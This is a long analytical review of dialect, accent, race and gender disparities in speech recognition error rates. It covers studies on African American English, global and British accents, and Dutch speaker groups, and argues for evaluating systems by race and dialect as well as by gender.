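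DARLA is a weak recogniser by current standards. In *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* (2022), its word error rate was 59.5% for Southern speakers from the Appalachian region and 47.2% for speakers of the Midland dialect, to the north. But the Linguistic Society of America's *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Lai in December, describes a spot check with a newer end-to-end system that suggests the vowel errors persist. It also describes a new analysis of interviews with the speakers. Those who reported adjusting or suppressing their accent were still misheard, mostly because of the vowel shift. People can avoid a word they know outsiders will notice, but they may have little conscious control over their vowels. If so, advice to "speak more clearly" to a machine won't help much.

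### Rhythm

People also differ in how much their vowels vary in length. One measure of this, VarcoV, divides the standard deviation of a phrase's vowel lengths by their average and multiplies by 100. If the vowels average 100 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, VarcoV is 50. Dividing by the average makes fast and slow talkers comparable.

For *Exploring Sources of Racial Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Lai and Holliday (2023) recorded 20 Black teenagers who spoke African American English and 19 white adults reading the first paragraph of the Rainbow Passage. They cut the readings into 496 phrases, measured the timing of each and transcribed them with Deepgram, a commercial recogniser. The error rate was about 8 percentage points higher for the Black speakers. Phrases with more variable vowel lengths had more errors among the Black speakers but tended to have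 fewer among the white speakers.

Variable vowel timing can't explain the gap on its own. The Black speakers' timing was steadier on average than the white speakers', which should have helped them if variable timing raises their error rate. Age or equipment could also account for some of the 8-point gap, because the Black speakers were 15 to 19 and recorded at school, while the white speakers were 19 to 61 and recorded over the internet.

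Only the pattern within the Black group has held up. Lai and Holliday (2024), in *Rhythm and the role of rhythmic variation in speech recognition*, again found more errors where vowel lengths varied more. They suggest that the pattern may come partly from the vowels themselves, such as "ah" in place of the "i" in "ride". But their 2023 paper used the same vowel change to explain why Black speakers' timing varied less, and the change can't easily explain both findings. In the 2022 Appalachian study, two other timing measures failed to predict errors. For now, rhythm has the weakest support of the proposed causes.

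### Habitual "be" and missing "is"

The effect of a dialect's grammar is hard to test on its own because speakers who use the grammar usually use the dialect's pronunciation too. Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, separated the two by comparing two uses of "be". The habitual "be" of African American English, as in "I be in my office by 7:30" ("I'm usually there by then"), sounds the same as the "be" in "I'll be in my office by 7:30". If a system gets one right more often than the other, the sound of the word is not the reason.

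They found every "be" in the CORAAL interviews and marked by hand whether it was habitual. After they removed those spoken by interviewers who were not Black, 376 habitual uses and 2,974 others remained. They then ran the recordings through Google's commercial system and DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser from Mozilla. A transcription counted as correct only if the "be" kept its grammatical role. Transcribing the habitual "I be in my office" as "I'll be in my office" was wrong because the second sentence describes a plan rather than a habit.

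| "Be" transcribed correctly | Google | DeepSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Other uses, from the utterance alone | 72% | 39% |
| Habitual "be", from the utterance alone | 33% | 8% |
| Other uses, from the speaker's whole turn | 77% | 49% |
| Habitual "be", from the speaker's whole turn | 29% | 15% |

Extra context helped Google's system with ordinary uses of "be" but made it slightly worse on habitual "be". You would expect this if the language model was pulling the transcript toward more familiar sentences.

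The gap remained after Martin and Tang accounted for background noise, speaking speed, the amount of context and errors in the surrounding words. Accounting for surrounding errors matters most, because sentences with a habitual "be" probably also contain more dialect pronunciation. In Google's transcripts of single utterances, the error rate for the words just before a habitual "be" was 55%, against 37% before other uses of "be". After the controls, this effect on neighbouring words was smaller and didn't appear in every test.

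Leaving out "is" or "are" has a larger measured effect than dropping a final consonant. In Mojarad and Tang's comparison of five systems, utterances with a missing "is" or "are" had error rates 9.7 to 13.6 points higher than utterances in which the speaker said the word. Some of this gap may come from how error rates are calculated. If someone says "They almost alike" and the system writes "They are almost alike", the extra word produces a 33% error rate because the speaker said only three words. Mojarad and Tang didn't examine what the systems wrote at that spot, so it's unclear how often this happened. In utterances that also had a word like "test", the gap was smaller, at 3 to 9 points.

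The researchers had expected a misheard "tes'" to make a missing "is" harder for the systems to handle. Instead, the combined penalty was roughly the sum of the two separate penalties, although the data can't rule out a moderate interaction.

The 2020 audit found only about one grammatical feature per hundred words, but a missing "is" does a lot of damage in the few utterances where it occurs, so a large penalty for grammar is consistent with the audit. This damage occurred even in the three systems that have no separate language model. Mojarad and Tang point to a 2026 experiment by Magaro and colleagues, in which Whisper and two other recognisers beat human listeners on normal sentences but only matched them when the surrounding words were scrambled. Recognisers that rely this heavily on word order will tend to make errors when a speaker's grammar changes it.

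### What the networks retain

An error count shows that a system failed on "tes'" but not where in the network the error began. Mojarad and Tang (2026) examined the networks layer by layer in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*. They took 6,760 words such as "test" and "hand" from CORAAL, about half of them with the final consonant dropped, and ran the utterances through wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper's encoder. At each of 12 layers, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the network produced, without changing the network itself. If a simple probe can recover information from those numbers, the network has kept that information.

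The first probe distinguished dropped consonants from pronounced ones, typically with 70% to 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For the second, Mojarad and Tang used words that end in "nt" or "nd". They trained the probe on the "n" that remained when speakers dropped the last sound, then tested it on fully pronounced endings. At the best layers, it distinguished "nt" from "nd" with 93% to 96% accuracy. Mojarad and Tang conclude that the networks treat "tes'" as a variant of "test" rather than as a different string of sounds.

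That may be too generous, because the networks process the whole utterance, so the numbers for an "n" can also reflect which word it belongs to. Mojarad and Tang used different speakers for training and testing and limited how often any word appeared, but the same words could appear in both sets. The probe may have partly learned to tell "went" from "hand". The lower score on the first task is also hard to interpret, because alignment software supplied the labels. When two people later coded a sample of such words for the five-system study, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, and the software's labels matched one person's 64% of the time and the other's 41%.

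If the result holds, the errors with dropped consonants start later, when the system turns its internal numbers into text. This is a guess about where to look for the cause, because the probes didn't measure transcription errors.

### Missing training data

The usual explanation for all these errors is that the systems were trained on too little African American English. *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition* says the acoustic model had too little such speech, citing the 2020 audit, and the language model too little such text, citing the habitual "be" study. Neither of those studies tested the explanation, and Martin and Tang only call it "probable" that most language models had not been trained on the dialect's grammar.

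There is good evidence that African American English is scarce in the data. Mojarad and Tang's five-system study cites Deas and colleagues, who counted it in between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open text collections used to train language models. Common quality filters also removed it more often than Mainstream US English. This matters more now that many recognisers use a large language model to produce the transcript. Martin (2022) found that habitual "be", "done" and "ain't" were rare in four standard speech collections, including LibriSpeech, Fisher and Switchboard.

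DeepSpeech, whose training data included those three, got habitual "be" right 8% of the time. This is the closest any of these studies comes to connecting known training data to a known failure. But DeepSpeech also got only 39% of the other uses of the word right, so it recognised these interviews poorly in general, which the scarcity of one construction can't explain.

Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) found that further training on Black speech reduced a recogniser's bias but did not eliminate it. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, also found a partial improvement, and found that recording quality had a large effect.

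More ordinary training data seems to help much less. Two systems in the five-system study shared a design, but one was trained on 2,500 hours of speech and the other on 250. The larger one's overall error rate was only 1.1 points lower, and its penalty for a missing "is" was, if anything, bigger. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 and found that the gap between Mainstream US English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking. Both findings fit the missing-data explanation, because ten times as much mostly mainstream speech still contains very little dialect, but they would fit equally well if the problem lay in how the networks learn.

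To settle this, researchers would need to train the same network several times on the same number of hours, changing only the share of African American English. None of the studies above did that. The closest is a study of Irish by Lonergan and colleagues (2023), in which the recogniser performed unequally across dialects even though its training data were balanced across them.

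## Gaps for other accents and groups, and whether newer systems have closed them

Recognisers also make more mistakes for people from some countries and cities, for second-language speakers and for children. Several studies of these gaps also compared men and women on the same recordings, and the gender gap was usually smaller.

### English around the world

The Speech Accent Archive is an online collection of recordings in which everyone reads the same short paragraph, beginning "Please call Stella". Linguists wrote the paragraph to include most of the sounds of English. For *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022), DiChristofano, Shuster and colleagues ran recordings of 2,713 people from 171 countries, with 212 first languages, through the transcription services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in 2021. Because everyone read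 the same text, wording could not explain a gap, as with the matched phrases in the 2020 audit.

They scored the transcripts by word information lost (WIL) instead of word error rate. With H as the number of words the system got right,

WIL = 1 − H² / ((H + S + D) × (H + S + I))

This multiplies the share of spoken words that the system got right by the share of words in its transcript that were right, and subtracts the result from 1. In the first section's sentence about the late bus, both shares were eight out of ten, so the information lost is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.36. Unlike the word error rate, the measure can't go above 1.

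Native English speakers scored 0.14 lower (better) on average than other speakers. The gap was 0.17 for Google, 0.14 for Amazon and 0.11 for Microsoft. Among the ten most common first languages, Dutch and German speakers came closest to native English speakers, and speakers of Mandarin, Spanish and Russian had the worst transcripts.

A regression then estimated the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. The traits included age, sex, the age at which someone began speaking English, time spent in an English-speaking country, and whether their first language was Germanic, like English. Being born in a NATO country was still associated with better transcripts on all three services. For Amazon, a speaker who would otherwise have scored 0.16 would have scored about 0.12, where lower is better.

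DiChristofano and colleagues treat NATO membership as a measure of closeness to American power, and argue that speech recognisers reproduce an old hierarchy of Englishes. I don't think the regression is enough to support that argument. NATO countries are mostly European, and their people may differ from other speakers in how they were taught English at school or how closely their languages resemble it. A single yes-or-no variable for Germanic languages won't capture all of these differences.

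Gender mattered less. Amazon and Microsoft did slightly worse on men than on women, and Google showed no reliable difference. The effect of being male was a quarter the size of the NATO effect for Amazon and half its size for Microsoft.

Most of the speakers had lived in the United States, so the researchers used each service's American setting. For Google they also tried all 16 of its national English settings, including those for India, Nigeria and Singapore, and kept the best transcript for each person. This isn't possible in practice, because identifying the best transcript requires the correct text. The gap between first-language and second-language speakers was still 0.14. It was 0.10 when the researchers chose the best transcript only for second-language speakers and kept the American setting for everyone else.

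*The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues, 2023) contains almost 40 hours of video calls between friends with a wide range of accents. The best system had an error rate of 19.7% on these calls, compared with 2.7% on clear American readings. That gap overstates the effect of accent, because one test is conversation and the other is reading. Comparing accents within the calls gives better evidence, and every system did worse on Indian, Jamaican and Nigerian English.

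### British cities and social class

The gaps also appear within one country. *Language variation and algorithmic bias* (Markl, 2022) tested the British English versions of Google's and Amazon's services on recordings of 102 sixteen-year-olds from nine cities in Britain and Ireland, each reading about a minute of "Cinderella" for a linguistics project around 2000.

Amazon did best on the Cambridge speakers, with an error rate of about 11%. Its rate was about 9 percentage points higher for Belfast and Bradford, 6 points higher for Liverpool and 5 points higher for Newcastle. Google made many more errors overall. It did best on the London speakers, at about 35%, and only its rate for Belfast was reliably higher on average, by 9 points.

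The speakers from each city differed in ethnic and language background as well as region. The London speakers were of Caribbean descent, the Bradford speakers were bilingual in Punjabi and English, and the Cardiff speakers were bilingual in Welsh and English. Markl interprets the results as a bias towards prestigious accents, but notes that Google's good performance on the London group complicates this, since some ways of speaking among young Londoners from ethnic minorities are also stigmatised.

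On Google's service, the gender gap varied by city. Women tended to have lower error rates than men in London but much higher ones in Belfast. These differences would have partly cancelled out in a benchmark that pooled the nine cities. One Belfast woman had an error rate of 60% on Google and 9% on Amazon, and most of Google's errors were omitted words.

Markl also looked at which errors the systems made. Many Belfast speakers say "hair" much as a Cambridge speaker says "her", and the systems wrote "her" for several of them. A recogniser trained mostly on speech from southern England would make this mistake, and the vowel errors on Appalachian speech suggest a similar explanation. Other mistakes had little to do with accent. In "the ball would be held", Amazon turned "would" into "will" in 47 of the 102 recordings and Google in 41. The words sound quite different, so Markl suspects that the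 language model caused the error.

Class is harder to study because few speech collections record it. In *Classist Tools*, Curry et al. (2024) labelled 95,000 film lines by social class, ethnicity and regional variety, and found significant gaps by all three in speech recognition and two text tasks. This is useful evidence that class matters, but the speakers are actors, whose working-class accents may be inaccurate or stronger than those of most working-class people.

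### Dutch speakers by age, region and first language

The Dutch evidence is more detailed because one collection, called Jasmin, covers children, teenagers, older people and second-language speakers. Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained their own recogniser on 483 hours of Dutch and tested it on Jasmin. These are its error rates when people read aloud:

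| Group | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Native teenagers (12–16) | 18.4% |
| Native older adults (65 and over) | 24.2% |
| Native children (7–11) | 35.3% |
| Non-native children (7–16) | 55.1% |
| Non-native adults (18–60) | 56.9% |
| All female speakers | 35.4% |
| All male speakers | 37.2% |

The gap between native and non-native speakers averaged about 30 points, while the gap between men and women was under 2. Someone who tested only for gender would have concluded that the system was nearly fair.

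Error rates varied most by region among older people, probably because they have stronger regional accents than teenagers. The error rate was 35.7% for older people from the south of the Netherlands and 17.0% for those from the north. Among teenagers, the rates for the four Dutch regions were within about 6 percentage points of each other.

All the system's training speech came from people in the Netherlands aged 18 to 65. Flemish speakers from Belgium were missing, and Flemish teenagers had an error rate of 40.5%, around twice that of Dutch teenagers. Children and people over 65 were also missing, and they had higher error rates than teenagers. But Dutch teenagers aged 12 to 16 were missing too, and they had the lowest error rate of all. So absence from the training data isn't enough to predict which groups will have high error rates. It also matters how much a group's speech differs from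 the speech that was included.

The non-native adults' level of Dutch made almost no difference to the error rate, which was 57.2% for complete beginners and 57.0% for people two levels higher.

Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, used the Jasmin recordings again to test nine systems from Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, plus three of their own. The largest gaps were 41.4 points between native and non-native speakers, 16.1 between age groups and 11.7 between genders. Jasmin has no native adults between 17 and 64, so the researchers had to compare non-native adults with native teenagers, who are the easiest group to transcribe. Some of the non-native gaps therefore look larger than they would against native adults of the same age.

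### Sixteen systems over four years

Metzger and colleagues tested whether these gaps shrink as companies train larger models on more speech, using 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025. The series starts with Mozilla's DeepSpeech and ends with Meta's Omnilingual, and includes three versions of Whisper and more recent systems from Alibaba, Nvidia and Google.

They started with 39 collections of accented English and kept four. They rejected the others for reasons such as missing accent labels, no first-language English speakers to compare with, or too much noise. The four are:

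- the Speech Accent Archive, with 12 accents;
- L2-Arctic, with recordings of speakers of six other languages;
- OpenSLR-83, with six accents from Britain and Ireland;
- ALLSTAR, with 22 accents of students at Northwestern University.

They split L2-Arctic into scripted and unscripted speech and ALLSTAR into four sets of readings, which gave eight datasets. The developers of the 16 systems had not reported results on any of them. The datasets are not fully independent because four of them come from the same group of students.

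In each dataset, Metzger and colleagues picked the accent with the highest average error rate across all 16 systems and subtracted the error rate for a standard accent from it. The standard was Mainstream US English in seven datasets and standard southern British English in OpenSLR-83. The average gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English in OpenSLR-83 to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

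To see whether the gaps were shrinking, they ranked the systems by release date and by size of gap and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of −1 would mean that every new system had a smaller gap than the one before. They found statistically significant narrowing in only two datasets, OpenSLR-83 (−0.75) and scripted L2-Arctic (−0.60).

Even those two have caveats. In L2-Arctic, the system that did best on Vietnamese speakers still had a 10-point gap. In OpenSLR-83, the gap grew again over the last few releases, returning to its four-year average of 9.2 points with the newest system.

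With only 16 systems, though, a correlation has to be about 0.5 in size to be statistically significant, so a modest narrowing in the other six datasets could easily have gone undetected. Metzger and colleagues correctly describe their main finding as "no reliable decline", which is a weaker claim than "no decline".

### When a newer system is worse

The gaps went up and down because some newer systems were much worse than older ones for particular accents. Metzger and colleagues measured this with mean degradation, which is the average increase in error rate for an accent across all pairs of systems in which the later one did worse.

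Suppose four hypothetical systems, in order of release, have error rates of 50%, 12%, 20% and 10% on some accent. Of the six possible pairs, the later system is worse in only one, where the rate rises from 12% to 20%, so the mean degradation is 8 points. Mean degradation averages only the increases in error, so it doesn't reflect this accent's overall improvement from 50% to 10%.

| Dataset | Hardest accent | Mean degradation | Standard accent's mean degradation |
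|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, scripted | Vietnamese | 11.4 points | 3.9 points |
| L2-Arctic, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| OpenSLR-83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| ALLSTAR, short sentences, list 1 | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSTAR, short sentences, list 2 | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

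Setbacks were larger for the hardest accent in all eight datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in six. It was not significant in OpenSLR-83 or in the Speech Accent Archive, where the first Whisper also did badly on American speakers.

The largest single setback was 65 points, for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, reading short English sentences. It came between Whisper large-v2 in December 2022 and Meta's MMS five months later. MMS was also behind the largest setback in four of the other datasets. These results reflect the design of MMS more than a trend over time, since Meta built it to cover more than 1,000 languages and didn't expect it to beat Whisper on English. Its errors look like phonetic spelling. For example, when a Korean speaker said "please call Stella. Ask her to bring", MMS produced "please costella escr to bring".

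When a newer system makes more errors for some speakers, it does the most harm to those who can't choose to keep the old one, such as callers whose bank has just switched. Metzger and colleagues describe Nvidia's Canary as the top multilingual system on the Open ASR Leaderboard, with an error rate of about 5%, so a company that chose by leaderboard might well have picked it. But on Nkore speakers reading *The Little Prince*, Canary's error rate was 10 points higher than that of Whisper large-v2, which was two and a half years older. Canary transcribed "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say".

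### What developers test

Metzger and colleagues think developers release systems that are much worse for some accents mostly because they didn't look for the problem. Companies use test results to catch faults as well as to promote their models. When a company builds a model for a new purpose, such as covering more languages, it reruns the usual English tests to check that nothing has broken. If those tests contain mostly American speech, the company can miss a drop in accuracy for other accents.

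To check this, Metzger and colleagues went through the technical reports on the ten families of systems in their study and counted the English tests in each. Of 61 evaluations, 12 used a dataset whose creators had explicitly set out to include different accents or second-language speakers. Whisper had the most, with 4 of 14. Microsoft's WavLM and all three of Meta's families had none. (The paper's text names only three families with none and omits Meta's SeamlessM4T, but its own tally has four.)

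The count is rough and leaves out CORAAL, the interviews with Black Americans that supplied much of the evidence in the earlier sections, although OpenAI tested Whisper on them. Including CORAAL would make the total 13 of 61, a small change, but the omission is odd in an audit of whose English gets tested.

In another way the count is generous, because a test on a dataset with many accents doesn't help much if the developer publishes only an average score. American English is by far the most common accent in the English part of Common Voice, a large collection of volunteers' recordings, so a system could fail on a rare accent and still score well.

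### How strong is the case that the gaps persist?

Metzger and colleagues chose the hardest accent in each dataset, which makes the gaps larger than they would be for a typical accent. They defend the choice as common practice in fairness research, where researchers often look at how badly the worst-off group does. That is reasonable for measuring harm but less reasonable for measuring change, because they chose the accent by its average error rate over all 16 systems. An accent whose error rate fell from 50% to 10% would average about 30%, so the method would instead pick one that stayed at 35% throughout. The method therefore tends to pick accents that failed to improve, which biases the results toward finding no improvement. A fairer test would choose the hardest accent using the earliest systems and follow it over time, or follow all the accents.

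Some of the comparisons also use small or unbalanced samples. ALLSTAR has about five speakers per language on average. The Irish speakers in OpenSLR-83 are all men, while half of the southern English speakers are women, so the gap between them mixes accent with gender. In the unscripted part of L2-Arctic, the standard American accent is represented by a single recording that one of the researchers made, because the collection had no native speaker. I would set that dataset aside.

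Nearly all the recordings are also short readings. The clips from ALLSTAR's sentence lists average under two seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that all 12 of their systems made more errors on sentences of fewer than five words. When they joined short clips into longer recordings, Whisper large-v2's error rate fell by about 12 points on average. A system with more context can often work out an unfamiliar pronunciation, so the gaps may differ in a long meeting or lecture.

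The series also combines systems from different makers with different aims. Metzger and colleagues say they did this deliberately to describe what the field as a whole produced. But a rise from one system to the next can therefore reflect a change of maker. Even a single maker's results are noisy, as the adaptation experiment with six random seeds showed.

Comparing versions of one company's system avoids the first of these problems. Zhang and colleagues tested Microsoft's Dutch system in June 2024 and again in July 2025. The newer version was worse in 19 of the 20 combinations of five speaker groups and four kinds of speech. Microsoft's separate Flemish system barely changed.

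In the Dutch system, the gap between non-native adults and native teenagers shrank for three of the four kinds of speech. In two of those three, the system had become worse for both groups, but more so for the teenagers, so the smaller gap benefited neither group, as with Whisper on Fair-Speech.

The biggest limitation for the question of race is that none of the eight datasets contains African American English. Seven of them cover people who learned English as a second language, whose difficulties come partly from the sounds and habits of their first language, whereas most speakers of African American English grew up speaking English. The one dataset of native regional accents, OpenSLR-83, shows the clearest narrowing over time. No comparable series tests many generations of systems on the same recordings of Black Americans. Metzger and colleagues show that newer systems don't reliably close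 accent gaps, which is a good reason not to assume that the racial gap is closing, but it isn't evidence that the gap has stayed the same.

### Accents inside the networks

If more training doesn't remove accent gaps, the networks may not be learning to treat a word as the same word when it is spoken in different accents. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for signs of this in two sizes of Whisper and two Nvidia models, Parakeet and Canary.

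They scored each speaker's first language from 0 to 100 by its distance from English. Across six datasets, error rates generally rose with distance, except in Fair-Speech, where the trend was reversed. After adjusting for differences between datasets, they found that the smaller Whisper made roughly 50% more errors at the most distant end of the scale than at the closest end. Distance explained between 1% and 56% of the variation in errors, depending on the dataset and model, so its influence is real but often small.

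They then averaged the numbers that each layer of a network produces for first-language English speakers' recordings, and measured how far each second-language speaker's recording was from that average. In Whisper, speakers whose first languages were more distant from English were further from the average. This became clear in the early to middle layers and lasted through the later ones. Maps of the recordings also showed stronger clustering by first language in the deeper layers. In an ideal recogniser, differences between accents might instead shrink as the sound is turned into words.

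Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models preserve accent differences instead of smoothing them out. Some of the separation between accents could come from the recordings, because the datasets differ in their languages and recording methods. Speakers in a cluster might share a microphone or a room as well as an accent.

Canary's results also count against the idea that separation causes errors. It kept speakers with distant first languages apart as clearly as the other models did, but the separation was less closely linked to its errors, and its error rates generally rose the least with distance. A network can apparently encode an accent and still transcribe the words correctly. Cheng and colleagues also worry that someone with access to a model's internal numbers could work out a speaker's background from them without asking.

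## The case for testing race and dialect as well as gender

Newer systems don't reliably close the gaps between accents, so someone has to keep measuring those gaps. The argument for measuring by race and dialect, and not only by gender, has three premises:

1. A system's results for men and women do not predict its results for Black and white speakers.
2. An average over all speakers can hide a much higher error rate for one group.
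3. Recognition errors cost the people whose speech the system gets wrong.

If all three premises are true, a company that checks only for gender, or publishes only an average, can unknowingly release a system that fails many Black speakers, and those speakers suffer the consequences. The first two premises are largely arithmetic. The third needs evidence about people's lives, which is more limited.

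### Gender gaps do not predict racial gaps

Studies disagree on whether recognisers make more mistakes for men or for women. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) write in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* that most studies found higher error rates for women, but only three of the nine studies they cite did. Three found no significant difference, two found lower error rates for women, and in one the result depended on the recordings. The review also leaves out the 2020 audit, in which men had the higher error rate among both Black and white speakers.

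Training data may explain part of the disagreement. Patel and colleagues link women's higher error rates to a shortage of women's speech in the training recordings. They add that a surplus of women's speech did not make systems worse for men unless the systems trained only on women's speech.

Comparisons by race have been more consistent than those by gender. The same review cites four studies that compared speakers of colour with white speakers and one that compared skin tones, and in all five the systems did worse for people of colour or people with darker skin. The evidence is uneven, because one study inferred race from ZIP codes and another found a reliable gap for YouTube but not for Bing. Still, the likely direction of a racial gap is predictable, unlike that of a gender gap.

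The 2020 audit's error rates show how much a gender comparison can miss. Suppose a company tests a system on speakers who are 90% white and 10% Black, with as many men as women in each race and the same number of words from everyone. Suppose also that the system makes errors at the rates Koenecke and colleagues found: 41% for Black men, 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women. (This is an illustration. Nobody ran this test, and the rates come from 2019 software.)

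| Group | Calculation | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.9 × 21% + 0.1 × 41% | 23.0% |
| Women | 0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 30% | 18.3% |
| White speakers | (21% + 17%) / 2 | 19.0% |
| Black speakers | (41% + 30%) / 2 | 35.5% |

A gender benchmark would show a gap of about 5 points, with worse results for men, but it would miss the racial gap, which is about 17 points when men and women are weighted equally.

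The company might then try to close the gender gap. Nine in ten of the men in its test are white, so cutting white men's error rate by 5 points lowers the men's overall rate by 4.5 points, while the same improvement for Black men lowers it by only 0.5 points. If the engineers cut white men's rate from 21% to 16% and change nothing else, the men's rate falls to 18.5%, almost level with the women's 18.3%, and the system passes. But the racial gap grows to 19 points.

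Tests on real recordings can also find a racial gap without a significant gender gap. In *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper on 12 hours of online maths tutoring by 18 Black and 16 white tutors, matched on pronouns, approximate age, utterance length and background noise. The word error rate was 48% for the Black tutors and 39% for the white tutors, a gap large enough to detect even in this small sample. They found no significant difference between tutors who used "he" and tutors who used "she", though with so few tutors they could have missed a modest one.

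The racial gap in the words Whisper dropped was almost entirely among tutors who used "he", a pattern that comparing tutors by race or gender alone would not show. On short phrases that tutors of both races had spoken, Whisper dropped 21% of the words of Black tutors who used "he" and 15% of the words of white tutors who did. Among tutors who used "she", the rates were 19% for Black tutors and 18% for white tutors.

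*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Harris and colleagues in which systems did worst for women who spoke minority dialects, whereas in the 2020 audit they did worst for Black men. Testing for gender is still useful, because if nobody can predict the direction of a gap, the only way to find it is to measure it.

### An average can hide a group

An overall error rate contains very little information about a small group. If a share p of the words in a test comes from Black speakers, whose error rate is B, and the rest comes from white speakers, whose rate is W, then

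average = W + p × (B − W)

The average includes the racial gap multiplied by p. In the example above, p is 0.1 and the gap is 16.5 points, so the gap adds 1.65 points. Eliminating it would lower the overall rate only from 20.65% to 19%, which someone reading a leaderboard couldn't tell from a small improvement for everybody.

In some collections the share is much smaller. VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speech, includes English in 15 European accents, but Metzger and colleagues point out that this accounts for only 29 of its 1,800 transcribed hours, or 1.6%. An error rate 30 percentage points higher on the accented English than on everything else would raise the overall rate by only about half a point.

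The tests that developers choose make this worse. Metzger and colleagues counted 24 families of English tests in the developers' technical reports, and only 7 were designed to include more than one variety of English. Developers always test Mainstream US English, often in several settings, such as audiobooks and telephone calls. They tend to test accents in fewer settings, if at all. Two of the developers relied on Common Voice, where volunteers read sentences from Wikipedia aloud.

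An average can also improve while some groups gain nothing. Patel and colleagues trained a recogniser on about 430 hours of Dutch by adult native speakers, then trained it again with extra copies of the recordings played 10% faster and 10% slower. This is a common way to make a system cope with more varied speech. They tested both versions on groups missing from the training data:

| Word error rate when reading aloud | Original training | With altered copies |
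|---|---|---|
| Native children | 41.6% | 35.1% |
| Native teenagers | 21.5% | 19.9% |
| Native older adults | 27.7% | 26.7% |
| Non-native teenagers | 52.2% | 52.8% |
| Non-native adults | 57.2% | 58.5% |
| Average of the five groups | 40.0% | 38.6% |

The average error rate fell by 1.4 points, but only native speakers benefited. The increases for non-native speakers are small enough to be chance variation between training runs, but the gap between the two groups would have widened even if non-native speakers' rates had stayed the same. Patel and colleagues advise researchers not to overemphasise averages, and to report error rates for each group and each type of speech.

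Testing Black speakers separately doesn't measure a racial gap unless there are other speakers to compare them with. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's paper on Whisper, tests the model on CORAAL's interviews with Black Americans, both as short clips and as full-length recordings, but does not split the scores by group. The second large version of Whisper had a word error rate of 19.6% on the 231 full-length interviews. The other long recordings in the paper are TED talks, podcasts, company earnings calls and clips from *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert*, none of which are interviews with white Americans in similar conditions.

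A reader can't tell whether Whisper's 19.6% error rate on CORAAL reflects the dialect, the informal conversation, the old cassettes or all of these. Koenecke and colleagues could measure a racial gap only because they could compare CORAAL with an existing collection of similar interviews from California. Whisper's score also combines results from towns such as Rochester and Princeville, whose median error rates in the 2020 audit were 20% and 38%. OpenAI deserves some credit for testing on CORAAL, and researchers can use the score to check whether a later version of Whisper does better on the same interviews. But they can't use it to tell whether Whisper serves Black and white speakers equally well.

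### What the errors cost users

A wrong word does little harm if the reader can guess the right one, so a higher error rate alone does not prove harm. The best-known evidence of harm is *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), a diary study by researchers from Stanford, Google and the research company dScout. They asked 30 African American users of voice technology to record their experiences for two weeks, using short videos and survey answers on their phones.

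Of the 30 participants, 28 said they changed how they spoke so that the technology would understand them. Errors frustrated 23 people and made 15 angry. One participant's phone called the wrong person, and another's dictated message came out with the opposite meaning, which wasted someone else's time.

The finding that 93% of participants change their speech doesn't describe Black users in general. The researchers chose the 30 participants from a survey of 1,865 people, and took only those who had experienced errors and believed the errors were caused by how they spoke. People who blame their speech for errors are probably more likely to change it. The study also had no white participants, and the researchers acknowledge that some problems, such as a phone dialling the wrong contact, may be just as common for everyone.

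Even these 30 people were divided on race. Of the 28 who answered, 15 agreed that they had to change how they talked because the technology did not understand people from their racial group, and 9 disagreed. The study is good evidence of what the problem is like for people who think they have it, but not of how many people have it.

Liang and Wassink surveyed a larger group between July 2023 and August 2025. They recruited 494 people and analysed the answers of 215: mostly Black participants in Atlanta, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, mostly Caribbean participants in Miami Beach, and mostly Native American participants in Tucson. From a list of problems with voice technology, 53.5% chose cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion. When the technology failed, 82.8% said they repeated themselves.

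When asked what they did when a system failed, 49.8% of participants, and 80% of those in Tucson, said they stopped using the technology. Other options included repeating the words and asking someone else for help. Liang and Wassink interpret the result as people abandoning speech recognition completely, but that seems inconsistent with their statement that all participants reported using voice technology regularly. Many people may have meant only that they gave up on that occasion. The Tucson figure also comes from just 25 people.

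Like the diary study, the survey has no comparison group of mainstream speakers, many of whom have probably also repeated themselves to a phone. Its interviews are more informative about the kind of harm. Several participants knew the systems hadn't been built for people like them but blamed themselves anyway. One person in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

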